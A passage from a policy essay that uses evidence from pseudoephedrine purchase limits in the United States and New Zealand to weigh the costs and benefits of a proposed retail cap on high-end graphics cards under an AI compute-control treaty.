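The federal cap rarely restricts lawful buyers. An adult who takes the maximum dose on the label, 240 milligrams a day, uses 7.2 grams in 30 days and stays under the 9-gram limit. The limits cause problems when one person shops for a family, or when a state sets a tighter cap. Kentucky's cap of 24 grams a year covers 100 days at the full dose, so someone with year-round allergies who starts on 1 January runs out on 10 April. The cap made straw purchasing harder, but the people with the greatest medical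 need for the product bore most of the burden.

### Mississippi's missing boxes

Getting a prescription is much more work for buyers than signing for a purchase, and the best figures on how requiring one affects sales come from Mississippi. In 2009, according to GAO, pharmacies there sold 731,522 boxes over the counter and filled 17,221 prescriptions for combination medicines that already needed one. In 2011, the first full year of the rule, they filled 187,680 prescriptions and recorded 3,328 counter sales, which may have been clerical errors or shops ignoring the law. The total fell by about three quarters, from about 749,000 to 191,000.

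That comparison understates the fall in sales. Walmart does not share its sales figures, so the 2009 total is too low, while the 2011 total is nearly complete because the state's prescription records cover every licensed pharmacy. If Walmart had sold a fifth of the state's boxes, the true 2009 total was about 930,000 and sales fell by closer to 80 percent. But some Mississippians bought the medicine in neighboring states, perhaps 90,000 boxes a year, so their purchases fell by less than sales in the state did. The figures also count a box and a prescription as the same amount, though both vary in size.

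Some of the boxes that went unsold under the rule would have gone to methamphetamine labs, so only part of the drop in sales was a burden on lawful buyers. The size of that burden depends on how much of the medicine methamphetamine producers had been getting before the rule. In Tennessee, the industry put their share at 3 to 5 percent of sales and the state's task force put it at 30 to 70 percent, and these estimates lead to opposite conclusions.

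This calculation assumes that everything sold in Mississippi in 2011, and everything Mississippians bought across the border, went to people treating congestion. If 5 percent of the 2009 boxes had gone to methamphetamine producers, lawful buyers gave up about 430,000 boxes a year. If the share was 30 percent, they gave up about 240,000, and above roughly 62 percent they gave up none. The burden of prescription rules is therefore heavy under the manufacturers' low estimate of diversion and light under the police's high one, and both sides had an interest in the figure they chose.

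### How much the prescriptions cost

Despite industry warnings, GAO found little sign that a prescription rule added to the workload of doctors or the wider health system. Physicians' associations in both states reported no real increase in appointments, and neither state's Medicaid program, which covers poorer residents, saw a significant rise in costs. Even a 2011 study commissioned by the manufacturers' association found that visits in Oregon did not grow significantly, because patients could get the prescription by telephone or fax.

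Complaints were rare too. Oregon's pharmacy board received a small number at first and then none, and Mississippi's received none at all. Two national patient and consumer groups had heard no complaints from either state, but neither had surveyed anyone since the rules began. The scarcity of complaints is weak evidence that the burden was light, because people who go without the drug rather than call a doctor seldom write to the pharmacy board.

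GAO declined to estimate the rule's total cost because nobody had data on what patients paid to get prescriptions, but a rough estimate is possible. Mississippi pharmacies filled about 170,000 more prescriptions in 2011 than in 2009. If one in ten of those patients had to see a doctor, at a cost of $100 in fees, travel and lost time, the visits cost $1.7 million. If each box that lawful buyers gave up was worth $10 more to them than its price, the forgone medicine cost another $2.4 to $4.3 million. The total is $4 to $6 million a year, and people without insurance would have borne more than their share.

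Public spending on lab cleanups in Mississippi fell from over $1 million in 2010 to less than $400,000 in 2011, a saving too small to cover the burden on lawful buyers. But treating a badly burned lab operator could cost more than $2 million, so preventing two or three such injuries a year would have been enough to cover it. The state also had to take fewer children out of lab homes, so Mississippi's rule probably did more good than harm while labs were common. The argument for the rule weakened as labs disappeared everywhere.

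### A substitute that does not work

When pseudoephedrine moved behind the counter, manufacturers reformulated many products with phenylephrine, a decongestant that nobody can turn into methamphetamine. If phenylephrine worked, the burden on people with colds would have been small, since they could have bought it off the open shelf instead.

Shoppers in Mississippi did not switch to phenylephrine when pseudoephedrine sales fell by hundreds of thousands of boxes. Sales of phenylephrine products rose from 1,137,699 units in 2009 to 1,155,900 in 2010, then fell to 1,087,800 in 2011. GAO suggested that buyers may have thought phenylephrine was useless, gone untreated, or used another remedy, and that some former pseudoephedrine buyers may have been supplying meth labs. The manufacturer had also recalled several phenylephrine products.

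Buyers who thought oral phenylephrine was useless were right. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, accepted the drug on the advice of a panel that reported in 1976. FDA's *Proposed Administrative Order (OTC000036)* (2024) describes how that judgment lost support. In 2007 a group of pharmacy professors petitioned the agency to raise the dose. An advisory committee found that the studies were about 40 years old, that they had included fewer than 200 people in total, and that only half showed a benefit. It asked for new trials.

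A drug company presented stronger evidence at the same meeting, from two trials that exposed volunteers to a controlled amount of pollen in a room. A single dose of 10 or 12 milligrams of phenylephrine relieved congestion no better than a placebo, while 60 milligrams of pseudoephedrine did relieve it. In later trials, quadrupling the phenylephrine dose made no difference. The professors, who had asked for a higher dose, now asked for the drug to be removed, and in September 2023 the FDA's advisers voted unanimously that the evidence did not support it.

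The FDA proposed removing oral phenylephrine from the over-the-counter monograph on 8 November 2024 and took comments until 7 May 2025. Chain Drug Review's *CHPA pushes back on FDA proposal to reverse oral phenylephrine's OTC status* reported that the manufacturers' association, CHPA, was disappointed, although the association had earlier conceded that many customers choose pseudoephedrine because it works better for them. In July 2026, *Should DayQuil be legal?* (Richman, 2026) still described a "glacial regulatory process". No final order appears to have followed by early December 2026. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Proposal to Remove Oral Phenylephrine from the OTC Monograph*, an order would take effect only a year after publication.

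Meanwhile the products stay on sale. Americans spent about $1.8 billion in 2022 on medicines containing oral phenylephrine, according to figures FDA staff gave the advisers. Most of those medicines also contain something useful, such as a painkiller. But if even a tenth of the money paid for the decongestant, buyers wasted $180 million a year. Lab cleanups and lab accidents cost an estimated $61 million in 2005, which is about half that amount after adjusting for inflation.

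The purchase limits are only partly to blame for buyers ending up with a decongestant that does not work. Anyone willing to ask at the counter could have bought pseudoephedrine, which does work, and FDA's *Key Information about Nonprescription, Over-the-Counter (OTC), Oral Phenylephrine* also recommends nasal sprays, which no state limits. The larger mistake, which evaluations of the retail laws hardly mention, was to let ineffective oral phenylephrine be sold as a substitute for pseudoephedrine for nearly two decades.

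### An arrest in Indiana

In 2009 police in Indiana arrested a woman who had bought one box of cold medicine for her husband and, within a week, another for her adult daughter. Together the boxes held 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine, more than the 3 grams state law allowed in seven days. Federal law would have let her buy that amount in one day.

No official body seems to have counted such arrests, so they may be very rare. The case still shows that the type of log matters to honest buyers. A stop-sale system would have refused the second box, which is far better than a criminal charge for a mother who has lost count of her purchases.

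Refusals also harm lawful buyers, though nobody knows how many of the customers the systems turned away were ill. The flags that Tennessee police put on buyers' licenses are a less visible burden. A flag doesn't affect the buyer until an officer acts on it, and the buyer has no way of knowing it exists.

### New Zealand's thirteen years without it

New Zealand went further than Mississippi and later reversed itself. In 2011 the government stopped pharmacists from selling pseudoephedrine without a prescription and moved it into a stricter class of controlled drugs, hoping to cut off supplies to methamphetamine producers.

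Pseudoephedrine then disappeared from New Zealand. According to the Ministry of Health's *Allowing sales of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine* (2024), a set of Cabinet documents, only medical practitioners could prescribe it, and they rarely did. Demand was so low that manufacturers let their product approvals lapse, and by 2024 no pseudoephedrine product was approved or available in the country. Mississippi avoided this because companies were still making the medicine for the rest of the United States.

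The rule's benefit is hard to find. Methamphetamine became cheaper and more available after 2011, as suppliers turned to importing the finished drug, and according to the Cabinet paper the rule had a minimal effect on overall supply. David Seymour, the minister responsible, was arguing for his own policy in that paper, and his officials noted that they had consulted few of the people affected. But the pattern closely matches the American one, and Newstalk ZB's *Cold and flu medicines with pseudoephedrine back on shelves by winter* reported that the repeal passed its final reading unanimously.

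New Zealand's Cabinet agreed to the change in January 2024. Companies needed fresh approvals, and ministers expected supply to take up to 12 months, but it took four. 1News' *Cold and flu meds with pseudoephedrine now back on the shelves* (2024) reported several brands on sale in pharmacies by 20 May, and the regulator has approved 11 products. Under the new terms, according to the Ministry of Health, customers talk to a pharmacist, who records their name and address, and pharmacists do not have to stock the medicine.

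Pharmacists had mixed feelings about selling pseudoephedrine again. In the Otago Daily Times' *Pseudoephedrine back on shelves in win for Seymour*, an Auckland pharmacist said she could not recall a pharmacy that had escaped robbery or a ram raid, in which thieves drive a vehicle into the shop. She welcomed an effective medicine but did not want the robberies to return. Others worried about the extra work during a shortage of pharmacists. No evaluation of the drug's return to sale seems to exist yet, so it is not known whether the robberies or the local methamphetamine labs have come back.

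A limit on graphics cards is unlikely to empty the shelves in the same way, because the United States is too big a market for Nvidia to abandon. The company would more likely do what it did for China and design a card just below the threshold. Lawful buyers, including the great majority who wanted only one card, would then get a slower card or one with less memory.

### Who buys expensive graphics cards

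A purchase limit on GPUs would probably cover only the top cards, those with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia does not publish sales by model, so any total for these cards is an estimate. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped worldwide in 2024. If a quarter went to the United States and 3 to 4 percent of those were top cards, Americans bought roughly 300,000 top cards that year.

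Steam's monthly hardware survey gives a lower estimate. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, has had some 130 million monthly users. By the end of 2024, a little over two years after the RTX 4090 went on sale, about 1 percent of surveyed machines had one. That is about 1.3 million cards, or 600,000 a year worldwide. If a quarter of those were sold in the United States, the figure there would be 150,000 a year. The survey misses cards in machines used only for work, so 300,000 is still a reasonable guess, but the true figure for 2026 could easily be half or double that.

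Gamers are presumably the largest group of buyers, though no reliable breakdown seems to be public. Most want one card every few years and would hardly notice a cap. Other buyers want several. Artists and small studios render animations on machines with two or four cards. Because each card can render a separate frame, four cards finish almost four times as fast as one. University groups buy gaming cards because their grants cannot cover data-center GPUs. Small software firms use gaming cards to test and adapt AI models, and local computer builders buy them by the dozen to resell inside finished machines.

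For these buyers the cost of a cap is mainly waiting. Someone who wants n cards and may buy one a month loses

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

card-months of use before the set is complete: 6 for four cards and 28 for eight. If a card earns its owner what it would cost to rent one, say 60 cents an hour for 200 hours a month, the delay costs $720 for the four-card artist and about $3,400 for the eight-card laboratory. Both could live with that. But a monthly cap does little to stop anyone from collecting cards, and under the stricter cap of one every three years the artist would wait nine years for the fourth card. A cap tight enough to slow a determined collector amounts to a ban on small studios.

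Exempting businesses would ease the burden on companies, but it would also give straw purchasers a new way around the cap, because registering a small company is cheap. Freelancers and hobbyists without a company would still face the cap.

A purchase log listing the names and addresses of people who own $2,500 graphics cards would also interest burglars more than a list of people who buy decongestants.

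### Lawful sales for each suspect one

The extra time at the till would cost little. At ten minutes a sale, logging 300,000 cards would take 50,000 hours, worth $1 million a year, or about $3 a card. The more serious question is how many innocent people the government would record for each purchase it wants to find. That ratio is

lawful cards logged ÷ cards bought for a harmful purpose.

Nobody knows the lower number, so the table shows several possible values, each with 300,000 lawful sales a year. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s are enough to cross the cluster threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and 3,000 could perform 10^25 operations in a year.

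| Harmful buying in one year | Cards | Lawful cards logged for each |
|---|---|---|
| One group collects 3,000 cards | 3,000 | 100 |
| Ten groups collect 38 cards each | 380 | about 790 |
| 100 people misuse one card each | 100 | 3,000 |
| One group collects 38 cards | 38 | about 7,900 |

Halving the estimate of lawful sales halves every ratio. Extending the law to cards with 16 gigabytes, which can also run useful models, might cover ten times as many sales and so multiply the ratios by ten. The ratios depend just as much on the number of misusers. If 10,000 Americans a year bought a top card to commit fraud, the ratio would fall to 30 lawful sales per misuser. A log would still be useless against them, because their purchases would look like everyone else's.

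For cold medicine in Tennessee, the industry's estimate of diversion implies 19 to 32 lawful grams for each diverted gram, while the police estimate implies 0.4 to 2.3. Even in the most favorable row of the table, the ratio is about three times the industry's upper figure, and the other rows are far worse.

The ratio also determines how often a flag is correct. If software flagged 90 percent of suspect purchases and 1 percent of lawful ones, and ten groups collected 38 cards each, it would flag 342 of the groups' purchases and about 3,000 lawful ones. About nine in ten visits from investigators would then be to lawful buyers. With a single group of that size, the figure would be almost 99 in 100. A 1 percent error rate is also optimistic, because most people buy a card only once every few years and the software would have almost no history to work from.

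Premise 6 therefore fails for a retail GPU cap, mainly because the gain is so small. A collector can defeat the cap by asking friends for help, which makes it hard to justify spending a few million dollars and keeping a national register of hobbyists. The dollar cost would be easy to justify if the cap kept dangerous systems out of the wrong hands.

### The case for an exemption and the reply to it

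Onni Aarne and James Petrie reach a similar conclusion in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, though their subject is an international agreement on AI chips that would have governments inspect data centers. They think governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs if officials made some effort to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them and to limit their usefulness for large-scale computing.

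They argue that governments and big companies would gain little from gaming cards, because inspectors and intelligence agencies would soon notice a data center full of them. Big companies already avoid the cards for legal and practical reasons, despite their better value. They add that criminals need only a few cards, and so many are already in people's homes that restricting new sales would hardly slow criminals down. The police would have to deal with those criminals anyway.

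Aarne and Petrie also suggest lighter measures. One is to ask distributors, at random, for proof that a sample of their cards went to ordinary customers. The arithmetic favors this over a full log. If inspectors check a fraction p of sales, the chance that they pick at least one of n diverted cards is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Checking 1 percent of 300,000 sales would mean contacting 3,000 buyers, and the other 99 percent would not be contacted. The sample would almost certainly include a card from a collection of 3,000, and would have a 32 percent chance of including one from a collection of 38. Inspectors would still have to recognize the card as diverted, and a straw purchaser could claim to have sold it. Another suggestion is a small tax on cards with fast networking or open-ended software, which would encourage manufacturers to make products like game consoles, on which owners cannot easily run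 software of their choice.

The case is weakest in its answer to improving software, which lets people do more each year with the same cards. Aarne and Petrie reply that these improvements also help whoever has the most computing power, so the leading developers stay ahead and can use their better systems to defend everyone else. On this view, governments need only control the frontier as it moves.

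Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to halt frontier AI development. Under it, the leading developers could not build stronger systems to defend against whatever hobbyists produce, while the hobbyists' cards would keep getting more useful for as long as software research continued. Exempt hardware would then be the obvious way to break the agreement, just as tablets became the obvious source of ephedrine after Congress exempted them in 1988. For anyone who accepts the need for a halt, this is a strong reason to count gaming cards towards the limit on clusters.

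It is a weaker reason to ration the cards in shops, since the treaty's duty to register falls on whoever assembles a large cluster, which excludes nearly everyone who plays games. Shops could log only sales of three or more RTX 5090s, the level at which Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring. If 2 percent of top cards sell in lots that large, the log would cover about 6,000 lawful cards a year instead of 300,000. That is about 16 lawful cards for each of the 380 suspect ones, a better ratio than the industry's own figure for cold medicine. The ratio would worsen once collectors learned to buy two cards at a time, because the log would miss those sales.
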